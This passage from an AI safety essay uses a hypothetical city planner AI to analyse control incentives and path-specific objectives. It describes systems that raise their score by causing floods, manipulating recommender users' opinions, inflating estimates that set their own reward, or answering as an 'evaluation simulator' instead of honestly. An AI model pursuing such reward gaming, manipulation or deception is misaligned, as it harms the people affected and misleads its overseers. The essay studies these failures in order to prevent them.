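Even unlimited experiments cannot determine the score when there is a recanting witness. A learning system can also go wrong for a simpler reason, which is that it sees only the combinations of events that its available actions produce. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) made this objection to Carey and colleagues' proposal that a recommender should choose posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions had not changed.

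One example is a mobile game in which a system picks each new player's first opponent and earns a reward for what the player then spends. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon was the key to winning, and buy it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designer has the system predict spending from how the player ranked the weapons before the match, with everything else as it was after the match.

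Suppose the system is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, so the player's knowledge of the game is the same after either match, and only the ranking differs. Once the designer restores the original ranking, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the expensive one.

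If the flashy weapon is a mace, the repair can fail. A player who loses to a mace begins to learn how to use one, so the match changes both the player's ranking of the weapons and their knowledge. The system now has to predict what a player would buy if they knew about maces but still ranked the weapons as before, and its data include no such player. Two predictors fit all the data. The repair works if the system learns the one based on the ranking, but if it learns the one based on knowledge, restoring the ranking changes nothing and the system keeps promoting the mace. Armstrong and Gorman trace this to mutual information, meaning that the ranking and the knowledge each carry information about the other. More data might eventually include such a player, but perhaps only an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents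 based on what this artist did.

The same thing can happen to the planner. Suppose it can train people either in a classroom or in a harsh outdoor course, which always teaches water skills and causes hardship.

| Course | Water skills | Share who meet hardship | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | No | 0.10 | 7 |
| Harsh | Yes | 0.40 | 28 |

Suppose water skills make no difference. A predictor that multiplies hardship by 70 fits both rows, and at a baseline hardship of 0.10 it gives each course 7 points. A predictor that ignores hardship and assigns 28 responses to people with water skills also fits both rows. Setting hardship to its baseline doesn't change this second prediction, so the harsh course still scores 28. The planner then gets credit for the effect of hardship because the predictor attributes it to skill.

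The city can rule out this error because there can't be more good responses than people in hardship, so with 10 people in trouble, no course can score above 10. A subtler version remains if hardships differ in severity. Suppose people from the harsh course respond well to severe hardships 90% of the time, while people from the classroom respond well to mild ones 70% of the time. The difference might come from the skills, which the city wants to reward, or from the severity, if real danger brings out courage that a wet basement does not. At a baseline of 10 mild hardships, the harsh course should score 9 if the skills are responsible and 7 if the severity is. Records of how its graduates cope with mild hardships would settle the question, but there are no such records if its graduates only ever face severe ones.

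One of the researchers behind the incentive theory replied to Armstrong and Gorman, accepting that a system without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, particularly when the variable and the utility are probabilistically dependent. The researcher explained that the group now preferred the name "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish such incentives from side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The researcher agreed that there might be subtleties here.

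Armstrong's description fits the planner better. The planner chooses the harsh course because its predictor gives the course credit that belongs to the hardship, so the hardship is not an accidental side effect of pursuing something else. The theorem about paths is still correct for the diagram with the cuts, but the planner has learned the wrong function for one of the remaining arrows.

Koen Holtman, in comments on the same post, was more favourable to the construction. He imagined a site that suggests five posts, one at a time, to a user who leaves at the first post they don't click on. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. The first panda post has a 40% chance of a click, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. A system that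 ignores its effect on opinions uses a 40% chance for every panda post, calculates an average of about 0.66 clicks, and shows the cats. The construction therefore weakens the incentive to manipulate, even though users' opinions may still change. Holtman preferred to say that it "suppresses" the incentive.

He also noted that the system needs an accurate model of each user's original opinions, which is hard to get in practice because click data mixes these with opinions that earlier posts have influenced. Learning from only one post per user would avoid this, but would leave far less data. The city has the same problem if its records of how people cope come from years when the planner was already at work.

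Holtman dealt with the mace by predicting spending as if neither the ranking nor knowledge had changed. In the game, this reduces profit somewhat. It would not work for the planner, because the city wants the planner to improve the skills, and training would earn no reward if both hardship and skill were held at their baseline values.

### Causing hardship in order to test people

A city that distrusts estimates might decide to count only the resilience it has observed. If O is the observation, the diagram then contains the path

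D → H → O → U,

and it admits an instrumental control incentive on hardship. The planner can raise its score by causing hardship so that people have a chance to prove themselves. If unproven residents count for nothing, "cause and support" scores 28 again and "prevent and support" scores 1.4. This happens even if the city cares only about how ready people are and sees no value in the floods.

A milder form of the same caution also creates the incentive. Suppose the city estimates the response rate from residents who met hardship, subtracts one standard error (the typical size of the error in a rate estimated from that many people) to allow for chance, and multiplies the result by the baseline of 10. If exactly 2, 10 or 40 residents meet hardship and the observed rate is 70%, the scores are as follows.

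| Action | People observed in hardship | Standard error | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent and support | 2 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| Support | 10 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Cause and support | 40 | 0.07 | 6.3 |

People are equally well prepared in all three rows. The planner gains by flooding them only because a larger sample makes the city more confident.

The planner can also want a test for the information it provides. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* defines a variable as having positive value of information if knowing its value can improve expected utility. Suppose half the residents respond well 70% of the time with or without training, while the other half do so 30% of the time without it and 70% with it. The planner has 50 training places. If it assigns them at random, half of the people who need training don't get it, and the score at the baseline is 6. If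 it knows who needs training, the score is 7. A small spring flood that revealed who needs training would be worth up to 1 point, even though the planner gets no points for the flood itself.

*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) illustrates how much more an observer can learn by changing people's circumstances than by just watching. In its simulations, a "leader" tries to work out which of several types an agent belongs to from partial observations of its movements. The leader can offer rewards in certain places to make the types behave differently from one another. It identified 28.73% of agents correctly on average without these rewards and 57.12% with them. A planner that controls the flood defences could use floods for the same purpose as these rewards.

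The path-specific objective can block this motive too, but only if the designer includes observation in the diagram. The designer must set hardship to its baseline value everywhere it has an effect, including on what the planner observes and therefore on whom the planner trains. If the designer fixes hardship only where it enters the response, the path through observation stays open.

### Measuring readiness without imposing hardship

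The least harmful test is to ask people what they would do. A questionnaire can reach residents whom the repairs kept dry, and it can describe exactly the hardship in the baseline. But people may misjudge themselves or give the answer that sounds best. If Hurka's psychologists are right that small features of a situation often decide how people act, a short description will also leave out much of what matters. Suppose 90% of residents say before a storm that they would help a neighbour, and 60% of those whom the storm then reaches do. The city could scale later answers down by a third. The correction would stop working once the planner had a reason to improve the answers, because teaching residents what to write on the form is easier than teaching them skills they would need in a flood, such as swimming.

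Drills come closer to real hardship. A resident who knows that the flood is not real can still show skill, and perhaps some of the proper feeling that Moore found in an audience at *King Lear*. Courage is harder to test with a drill, because a drill that frightens people is itself a hardship, like a false alarm, and the objective has to count it as a hardship the planner causes.

Voluntary challenges, such as a hard mountain walk, impose nothing on anyone who declines, but the people who accept are unlikely to be typical. In the example with 50 training places, the average untrained resident responds well 50% of the time. If four fifths of the volunteers come from the half who already cope, the volunteers' rate is 62%. The city could correct for this if it knew which half each volunteer belonged to, but it wanted to use the challenge to find that out. A planner that earns points for evidence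 also gains by pressing people to volunteer.

Hardship that occurs anyway provides evidence of real responses without adding to anyone's troubles. This works only if the planner has no influence over the hardship, which excludes floods it could have prevented by repairing the walls. Evidence from other cities is safer, and it removes the problem with the cautious score because the planner can't enlarge the sample by flooding its own streets. The city could compare people's questionnaire answers with their actions in storms elsewhere, then apply the result to its own residents. This combination looks better than any of the methods alone, but it assumes people in the two places answer and act alike. None of these methods would distinguish Easton from Weston, because each one tests a resident either with the course or without it.

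### Could the system make the estimates itself?

A capable system might predict people's responses better than any questionnaire. The city could train it on residents who did meet hardship, where evaluators can check its answers, and then ask it about residents who did not. Friedl and colleagues show why accurate answers about the first group do not guarantee honest answers about the second. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. They call a system an evaluation simulator if it instead predicts which answer the evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluators are always right, an evaluation simulator gives the same answers as an honest system and gets the same reward.

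Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator instead of the honest system if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data and the training method has no preference between equally capable systems. If the evaluators already make mistakes during training, and the system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every fully capable system will be a simulator. A city whose evaluators overrate their own training courses could therefore get a system that also overrates them when judging residents who stayed dry. The first result shows only that training may produce a simulator, and it does not cover methods that examine how the system works inside. Friedl and colleagues hope for research on such methods but do not offer one.

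Better instruments sometimes settle this kind of question. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But no instrument can show how a particular resident would have behaved in a flood that never came. The city can check the system's averages against similar residents who met hardship, but it can never detect a false answer about one person. Even an honest system with all the experimental evidence could only guess whether it was in Easton or Weston.

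At the very least, the planner should not produce the estimates that determine its own score. If its decisions can affect them, there is a path from D through the estimate to U, and the planner can raise its score without training anyone by reporting that residents are braver than they are.

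## What changes if hardship itself builds character?

So far, a flood has affected the score only in the year it happened. But many people believe that living through one flood helps a person cope better with the next. If so, the planner can raise later scores by causing hardship now. The diagram then needs a node for character (C), meaning how ready a resident is to respond well, and V has to include next year's responses as well as this year's.

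```
D → H      D → S
H → V      S → V
H → C      C → V
V → U
```

The arrow from H to C differs from the arrow from H to V. A brave response to a flood logically requires some danger, but hardship is at most one of the causes of a brave character. Its effect could be weak or even negative, and something more pleasant might work as well.

### The path through character

Suppose the city uses the path-specific objective, which counts responses as if 10 residents met hardship this year and another 10, chosen at random, met it next year. Residents who actually met hardship this year respond well next year with probability 0.6, and the rest with probability 0.5. The training wears off after a year, and the planner doesn't repeat it.

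If the planner leaves the defences alone, 10 residents meet hardship this year, and the expected number of good responses next year is

10 · (0.10 · 0.6 + 0.90 · 0.5) = 5.1.

If it wrecks the defences, 40 residents do, and the number is

10 · (0.40 · 0.6 + 0.60 · 0.5) = 5.4.

| Action this year | Residents who meet hardship this year | Score this year | Score next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
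| Prevent and support | 2 | 7 | 5.02 | 12.02 |
| Support | 10 | 7 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| Cause and support | 40 | 7 | 5.4 | 12.4 |

The city held hardship fixed when it counted the occasions for a response, but it used the residents' actual character, which hardship can change. That leaves the path D → H → C → V → U open, as can be seen with the method Everitt and colleagues use to read control incentives off a graph. The planner gains only 0.3 points this way, compared with the 21 it gained through hardship under the raw count. But it was otherwise indifferent between these three actions, so 0.3 points is enough to make it wreck the defences. If the growth lasted and 10 residents met hardship in each of the next 20 years, the gain would be 6 points.

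The formula in Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this mistake because it uses the delicate state's default value wherever that state affects anything, including character. Next year's score is then 5.1 for every action, and the three totals are equal again.

A city could easily make the mistake anyway. Drills and questionnaires measure how ready residents are *now*, which includes whatever past floods did to them. To recover the baseline, the city has to estimate that effect and subtract it. Suppose it estimates that hardship raises the later response rate by 0.05, when the true figure is 0.1. After the planner wrecks the defences, the corrected score is

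10 · (0.54 − 0.05 · 0.30) = 5.25,

so the planner still gains 0.15 points. If the city's estimate is 0.2, the corrected score is 4.8, and the planner loses by causing the flood. It would then gain slightly from prevention, which scores 5.18. Overestimating the effect is therefore the safer error, but either way the city needs some idea of how strong the arrow is.

### What people say about their own growth

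Psychologists call positive change after a trauma "posttraumatic growth". They usually measure it by asking people afterwards whether, for example, the event brought them closer to others or made them stronger. Boals (2023) reports that more than half of people exposed to a potentially traumatic event claim at least moderate growth, and argues that most of this perceived growth is illusory.

Researchers need measurements from before the event to test such claims. *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009) used data from undergraduates who completed the same measures twice, two months apart, including 122 who had a traumatic experience in between. Two months is a short time for growth, but these students already believed they had grown. How much growth they reported was generally unrelated to how much their scores had changed. Students who reported more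 growth had also become more distressed, whereas measured growth was associated with less distress.

In *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, Gander and Wagner (2021) studied the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, using traits close to the ones the city wants. They recruited 366 German-speaking adults who had completed a test of 24 character strengths up to a year and a half before the pandemic, and 150 of them took it again afterwards. Participants believed they had improved on 21 of the 24 strengths, but the repeated tests showed increases only in humility and prudence. The figures below are in standard deviations.

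| Strength | Change people perceived in themselves | Change between the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bravery | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Kindness | +0.47 | −0.16 |
| Humility | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Prudence | +0.63 | +0.33 |

The measured changes in bravery and kindness were too small to distinguish from chance. Across the strengths, the typical correlation between perceived and measured change was only 0.07. Participants also rated a person close to them, and the pattern was very similar to their ratings of themselves but did not match the measured changes. A city therefore can't solve the problem by asking residents about their neighbours.

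Reported growth can predict worse mental health. *Changing for Better or Worse?* describes a study that tested 479 soldiers before they deployed to Iraq and followed most of them for 15 months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trauma of War, Illusion of Growth*, soldiers who reported growth at five months had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress at 15 months, even after the researchers accounted for early symptoms and stressful war experiences.

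These findings mean that the planner can have an incentive to flood people even if they don't grow from it. If flooded residents say they now respond well 60% of the time, when the true figure is still 50%, a city that trusts their answers will calculate the same 5.4 points as before.

### What changes when researchers measure before and after

*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) combined 122 longitudinal studies with 98,436 participants. It excluded studies that relied on people's own judgement of how they had changed. In the studies with measurements from before the event, self-esteem, relationships and the sense of mastery tended to improve after both bad and good events, with no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. Meaning and spirituality did not improve. Most of the studies with a control group found no significant difference between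 people who had been through the event and people who had not, so some of the improvement may have happened over time anyway.

If good events build character as effectively as bad ones, a planner with that objective would not need floods. But it might still use them if they were the easiest events to arrange.

Mangelsdorf and colleagues also distinguish growth from recovery, which only returns people to where they were. A city that first tests residents just after a flood could confuse the two. Suppose the flood lowers their response rate from 0.5 to 0.3, and the rate climbs back to 0.5 over the next year. The city would record an improvement of 0.2, although the residents had only regained what the planner took from them.

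The evidence is weaker still for compassion. Blackie and Jayawickreme's *What Does a Personality Science Approach to Post-Traumatic Growth Reveal?* introduces 15 articles on the subject, most of which report new data. One followed midlife adults for two years and found no significant average change in compassion or gratitude after major stressors, while life satisfaction fell. Another found no average change in empathy or helpfulness among young adults six to nine months after a major event. Among young Syrian refugees in the Netherlands, compassion declined slightly over 13 months, and the amount of adversity they had faced before migrating did not predict the change. A six-year study of Mexican-origin adolescents found that those who faced more adversity became worse at controlling their impulses and attention.

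These are averages, and most of the studies lasted only one or two years. Some people may grow while others get worse, and Blackie and Jayawickreme suggest that the life story a person tells may change more easily than their traits. Hardship could still build character in some people, but these findings give the city no reason to assume that a typical flood makes its residents more compassionate.

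The arrow from character to response has some support. In Gander and Wagner's study, people who had scored higher on bravery before the pandemic were more likely to report volunteering during it. The correlation was weak (0.18), so even if a hardship did build bravery, that might have little effect on later behaviour.

### People who have already met some adversity

The best-known evidence that hardship toughens people comes from *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* by Seery, Holman and Silver (2010). They asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 kinds of bad event, such as bereavement, assault or a flood, had ever happened to them and how often. They then measured distress, impairment in daily life, post-traumatic stress and life satisfaction over the following two years.

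On average, people who had experienced more adversity did worse on all four measures. But people who had experienced some adversity did better than those who had experienced a great deal or none. The best results tended to come from people with two to four adverse events.

Seery and colleagues also tested whether earlier adversity changes how people react to new adversity, which is closer to the planner's arrow. Among people with no earlier adversity, each additional standard deviation of recent bad events went with 0.27 standard deviations more distress. The increase was 0.12 among people with a lot of earlier adversity, and only about 0.03 at the lowest point of the fitted curve, which fell between those two groups.

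Seery and colleagues checked whether people with no adversity were younger, more isolated or less often employed than people with a little, and found no such differences. However, people with no adversity were less conscientious and less emotionally stable than those with two to four events. Toughening could explain this difference, but so could personality, although the curve remained when the researchers controlled for personality. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation. They also measured how people felt and functioned, not whether those people helped others.

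Experiments with random exposure would be more convincing, but those Seery and colleagues cite used monkeys. Young monkeys occasionally exposed to a stressor later coped better with new stressors than monkeys that had never been exposed to it. In people, the effect seems to depend on the type of hardship. Seery and colleagues cite evidence that living through one flood can soften the effects of another, and that a second divorce lowers life satisfaction less than the first. Repeated unemployment, by contrast, lowers it further each time.

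Studies of childhood adversity, however, mostly link it to lower resilience. *Child maltreatment and resilience in adulthood* reviewed 203 studies with 145,317 adults and found that people who had been maltreated as children were less resilient, with correlations between −0.08 and −0.33. *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* found that members of the Helsinki birth cohort who had experienced more childhood adversity were less resilient in old age. Some studies find a curve like Seery's, but it does not always hold over time. In *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity, children's emotion processing*, adolescents were least distressed at moderate levels of parenting stress when both were measured together, but this pattern did not appear when researchers used earlier stress to predict later distress. *The curvilinear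 relationship between stress and mental health* (Chen, Ma and Gan, 2026), a meta-analysis of such curves, calls for more attention to which people and outcomes researchers choose to study.

In the planner's example, any hardship raises the later response rate by 0.1, which this evidence suggests is too high. The average effect on compassion looks close to zero, severe hardship in childhood probably does harm, and a few manageable hardships may help some people.

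A curve would also give the planner a more selective incentive. About 12% of Seery's sample had experienced fewer than two bad events, while 69% had experienced five or more. A planner that treated the curve as causal and was rewarded for character would gain by protecting most residents from further hardship and making sure something bad happened to the most sheltered. A city that looked only at total hardship could miss this, because the total might well fall.

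### The cost of ignoring growth

If the city uses baseline hardship everywhere, it removes this incentive but also stops giving credit for growth through worthwhile challenges. Suppose 30 residents would otherwise have a quiet year, and the planner offers them a season of training with the lifeboat crew. The training is cold, tiring and sometimes frightening, and it raises their later response rate from 0.5 to 0.6. That adds 0.3 good responses next year, as many as flooding 30 people would. If the city counts the season as hardship, the planner earns nothing for either the training or the flooding, and it won't offer the training if the season costs money.

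Giving a planner no credit for growth has another drawback. If floods make people worse at coping, as severe hardship may, the planner isn't penalized for that damage either.

The city could try to credit the lifeboat season without crediting floods. It would add a separate node for chosen challenge (K), such as training, sport and study, and count the path D → K → C → V while holding suffered hardship at its baseline.

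A good way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person agreed to the difficulty, knew roughly what was coming and could stop. Severity is a worse test, since a marathon may hurt more than a flooded cellar. Psychologists have some reason to think that consent, warning and control also matter for growth. Seery and colleagues draw on Richard Dienstbier's theory that limited stress with time to recover toughens people, much as exercise does, while constant stress and complete shelter do not. They also mention an experiment in which infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water grew up less fearful than monkeys that could not. But these findings don't compare people who chose a difficulty with people who had it forced on them. The main argument for a separate node is that nobody has to suffer anything they did not accept. The city would still have to measure whether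 the challenges build character.

### When the planner can influence consent

Once consent separates the challenges that count from the hardships that don't, the planner gains by obtaining it. Suppose floods do nothing for character, but the lifeboat season still raises the later response rate to 0.6. In a calm year 20 of the 100 residents sign up, and after a flood 60 do, because they are frightened of the next one. With 10 later hardships falling at random, the expected number of good responses is 5.2 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. If A stands for agreeing to take part, the planner gains 0.4 points from the flood along

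D → H → A → K → C → V → U.

All 60 volunteers agreed, but 40 of them did so because of the flood. The planner could also get signatures without a flood, for example by offering counselling only to residents who finish the season, but people who sign up to keep their counselling have hardly chosen the challenge.

Consent is therefore another delicate state, and the city could treat it the same way as hardship. Someone other than the planner would write a standard notice describing the season, and the city would find out how many residents accept it in an ordinary year. If 20 do, the planner's score would depend only on how much the season helps those 20. If an improved season raised their response rate by 0.15 instead of 0.1, the score would rise from 5.2 to 5.3, but recruiting more people would not raise it.

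If the number of participants stays at 20 whatever the planner does, the planner could make the season much harsher than the notice promised and still get credit for all 20. To prevent that, the notice would need to set limits that the planner can't change, and participants would have to be free to leave without losing any other help. Even then, the planner would gain nothing by honestly explaining the season to another 20 residents who would have been glad to join.

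## Does hardship stay low once the incentive is gone?

If the city scores every action at baseline hardship, the planner gains nothing by causing floods or by preventing them. "Support", "prevent and support" and "cause and support" all score 7, although 10, 2 and 40 residents respectively meet hardship. Something other than the objective must therefore decide among the three, such as the order in which a program lists its options. If the planner picked one at random, about 17 residents would meet hardship on average, compared with 10 if it left the defences alone.

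Small differences in cost matter more than chance, because they push the planner the same way every time. Suppose the planner also earns credit for the resources it saves. Neglecting the defences until they fail puts as many people in trouble as wrecking them, and it frees maintenance money worth 1 point. "Cause and support" then scores 8 and wins. The planner still has no control incentive on hardship. If we kept the saving but returned hardship to its level under any other action, the score would still be 8, because the extra point travels along a path that misses hardship:

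```
D → resources saved → U
```

The flood is a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on their objective may still systematically affect the delicate state while pursuing something else.

Costs could also have the opposite effect. If sound walls cut the city's pumping bill by the same amount, "prevent and support" would score highest, with 8, and only 2 residents would meet hardship. The number of residents who meet hardship now depends on prices unrelated to how bad the floods are.

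Removing the incentive still makes the planner easier to deter. Suppose that wrecking the defences takes labour worth 1 point and saves nothing. Under the raw count, "cause and support" would score 27, against 7 for "support", so a fine would have to exceed 20 points to deter the planner. When the score uses baseline hardship, "cause and support" gets 6, so the 1 point of labour is enough to deter it. The planner no longer has a reason to defeat the city's other safeguards, but the city now relies on those safeguards to keep hardship low.

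### Harm that the planner does not intend

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility, so intention requires the same path through the graph as a control incentive. Sahbane and colleagues use a test much like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's: the agent would not mind choosing a different policy if the outcomes it wanted were going to happen anyway.

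Under the raw count, the planner intends the flood, because it would have no reason to touch the walls if hardship were fixed. With baseline credit and the 1-point saving, it would still neglect the walls, because it keeps the saving whether or not the neglect affects hardship. So it does not intend the flood, but 40 residents are in trouble under both objectives.

Carroll and colleagues define incentive more broadly, to include side effects. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence people's preferences if every optimal policy makes those preferences develop differently from how they would have naturally. In their example, an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The objective doesn't include anyone's preferences, but if random behaviour shifts preferences, a system that succeeds at the objective will shift them.

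By the same test, there is no broader incentive for hardship in the three-way tie, because "support" is one of the optimal actions and leaves hardship at its default level. With the 1-point saving there is one, because the only optimal action puts 40 residents in trouble. A city that wants to know whether its streets will flood should use the broader test. The narrower test is more useful for finding out *why* they flood, since it shows whether to look for the cause in the reward for courage or elsewhere in the objective.

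### Three conditions

Delicate state is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm on purpose). A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if that state is also stable (unlikely to be damaged by actions that aren't meant to harm it).

Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They borrow a distinction from computing, where a secure system withstands attackers and a safe one withstands ordinary use. Making people type a full command before deleting files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps with both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for systems that are safe but not secure.

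Hardship is only partly subtle. People disagree about which political beliefs are better, but hardly anyone disputes that fewer floods are better. It is harder to decide how much a flood should count against other things, and to separate hardships like floods from those that people choose. Farquhar and colleagues also call a state subtle if a reward for it would be unenforceable because the system can tamper with whatever delivers the reward. That would apply to hardship if the planner kept the city's records of who was in trouble. Designers may also leave a state out of the reward because it is someone else's job, just as judges may be asked to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. A city could tell its welfare planner to ignore floods because a flood agency deals with them, but this makes sense only while the planner has no influence over the flood defences.

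Hardship is plainly manipulable, since the planner can quadruple it by wrecking the walls. The doubtful condition is stability.

### Is hardship stable?

One reason to doubt that hardship stays low comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. It also predicts that side effects will be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. For example, streets stay dry because people built flood walls and keep mending them, and there are many more ways to weaken a wall by accident than to strengthen one.

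Another reason, specific to hardship, is that safety usually costs money. A planner that looks for savings will keep finding them in maintenance, inspections and spare capacity, because these cost money every year and seem to do nothing in most years.

However, most of what a city does hurts nobody, and people facing a flood move upstairs, warn their neighbours and complain to the council. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that already withstand competitive pressures, such as political preferences. Public safety has long withstood careless contractors and tight budgets. Farquhar and colleagues suggest the assumption may also be reasonable for systems that can be isolated. If the planner can only buy training courses, it is hard to see how its carelessness could flood a street. So a designer can make hardship more stable by giving the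 planner fewer powers.

These points are good evidence that hardship is stable under random choices, but an optimizer doesn't choose at random. Suppose the planner can save money in 200 ways, and only 2 of them weaken the flood defences. If it chose at random, there would be a 99% chance of no harm. But if those 2 ways save the most, because the flood walls are the largest item in the budget, the planner will choose one of them every time. Farquhar and colleagues have a similar worry about recommenders. The content that most interests a user might also radicalize them, in which case a system optimized only to interest the user would radicalize them too. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and connect them with Armstrong and Gorman's objection about mutual information.

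One example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no good way to prove that a system is stable. Anything that can be manipulated can be harmed by some behaviour, so they conclude that proving stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". In the running example, any saving, however small, is enough to put 30 more residents in trouble, so hardship is unstable. It is probably also unstable in any real city whose planner controls both the safety budget and the reward for saving money.

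### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in two small experiments in 2022. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is so slow that the agent earns only 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into the river to get past.

The delicate state is the person's position. The path-specific agent scores each action as if the person stayed where they are, so it expects to gain nothing from the short way while somebody is standing there. To measure the harm, Farquhar and colleagues calculated a second score that subtracts 11 points for barging, but they did not train the agents on it.

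| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary score | Score with the harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, error-prone | Adapts to the person's position | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally barges by mistake. Its two scores differ by 0.53, about a twentieth of the penalty, so the person ended up in the river in roughly one run in twenty. When this happens, the agent uses the harm by taking the short way and collecting the 10 points, although it would not cause the harm on purpose.

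Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, because taking the long way would not get the person out of the water. An agent that made the same mistakes but always took the long way would score only about 0.5 with the harm counted. Similarly, when the planner finds the walls broken, it trains residents for the floods that will follow, which is better than ignoring the floods. But the task has no action for pulling the person out, and the objective would not reward one. The planner likewise would train people to live with broken walls and have no reason to mend them.

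The barging task shows that the objective removes the incentive. It reveals little about whether hardship then stays low, because the agent can hurt the person only by barging, and an agent that makes no mistakes never barges without a motive.

### Drift without a motive

The second experiment used a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). That paper studied population-based training, which runs many learning systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Recommenders trained this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

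The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a system sees a sample of users, chooses an article for each and earns a point for every click. Users who click become more loyal, so they turn up more often. Users also become more interested in whatever topic the system shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since they thought it fair for a service to earn loyalty by giving good recommendations. They calculated the score that decides which systems get copied as if users' interests had followed their default course. They tried all three ways of filling in the default, and ran the simulation with 100 random seeds.

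Interests drifted more slowly with all three defaults, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as intended. But the drift did not stop. Even a policy that chose articles at random caused some, because users become more interested in anything they see. Accurate systems cause more, because they repeatedly show each user their favourite topics. Since this harm comes from recommending accurately, no change to the system's incentives could eliminate it. Holtman had anticipated this in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, where he wrote that if every available post changes people's opinions, then showing posts will change opinions however the system chooses them.

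*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* had proposed a different remedy, swapping the learning systems between groups of users so that no system benefits from the changes it has caused. This worked in simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues helped explain why when they found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but eventually made the systems more accurate, and users' interests then drifted further.

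Carroll and colleagues take the simulation as evidence that many real-world domains are not stable. It can't support that conclusion by itself, because it assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. The simulation shows that a path-specific objective can work as designed and still leave a large part of the harm in place, though how much would remain in practice depends on the real setting.

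No published experiment appears to have tested a path-specific objective on hardship. The closest later test, by Sahbane and colleagues, used two tiny games about deception. It compared the path-specific objective with a "shield", which starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only if a check finds no deception in it. Both methods prevented deception, but in one game the path-specific agent learned nothing, while the shielded agent learned the best honest policy. The shield's check has to try every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

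A city could build a shield that rejects any plan expected to put more than 10 residents in trouble. The shield would have to assess how much hardship a plan produces, whatever the planner's reason for choosing it. Simply adapting the check for deception would not work, because that check requires that the agent *intends* to influence the other player's decision. A hardship check with the same condition would approve the planner that neglects the walls to save money.

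### Charging for the hardship that happens

The city could also put actual hardship back into the score, but only as a cost. It would still credit responses at baseline hardship h̄, and it would separately subtract c points for every resident who really meets hardship. If s is the value of any resources saved, the score is

100 · h̄ · q − 100 · h · c + s.

With a baseline of 0.10 and the 1-point saving for neglecting the defences, the three actions with training score as follows.

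| Action | Residents in hardship | c = 0 | c = 0.02 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 10 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Prevent and support | 2 | 7 | 6.96 | 6.9 |
| Cause and support | 40 | 8 | 7.2 | 6 |

"Cause and support" puts 38 more people in trouble than "prevent and support" and saves 1 point, so it loses once c exceeds 1/38, or about 0.026. Under the raw count, each of those 38 people also adds q = 0.7 responses on average, where q is the chance of a good response, so "cause and support" loses only once c exceeds q + 1/38, or about 0.73.

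This makes the penalty much easier to set, because the threshold no longer rises as training improves. The planner also gains nothing by flooding sturdy residents or gathering a crowd of compassionate onlookers, because responses to extra floods earn no reward. All of this assumes that the city uses baseline hardship wherever hardship affects a response, including through its effect on character.

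A low threshold also lets the planner fund training over a wider range of penalties. Suppose the city can afford either prevention or training but not both. With baseline credit, the planner pays for training and maintains the walls at any penalty between about 0.033 and 0.25. Under the raw count, the range is only about 0.733 to 0.75. Below the range, the planner lets the walls fail, and above it, the planner spends the whole budget on prevention.

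The figure of 0.026 is the saving from one shortcut divided by the number of extra people in trouble, so it is not a recommended penalty. A shortcut that saved 1 point and flooded a single resident would be worth taking at any penalty below 1. A penalty just above 0.026 would also do little for prevention. If repairing the walls cost 1 point and spared 8 residents, the planner would do it only at a penalty above 0.125. The city can't list every shortcut in advance, so it should set c at what it would give up to spare one person a flood. This is a difficult judgement, but a mistake in it can only make the planner too careless or too cautious about floods. Under the raw count, a mistake could make floods worth causing for the sake of the responses.

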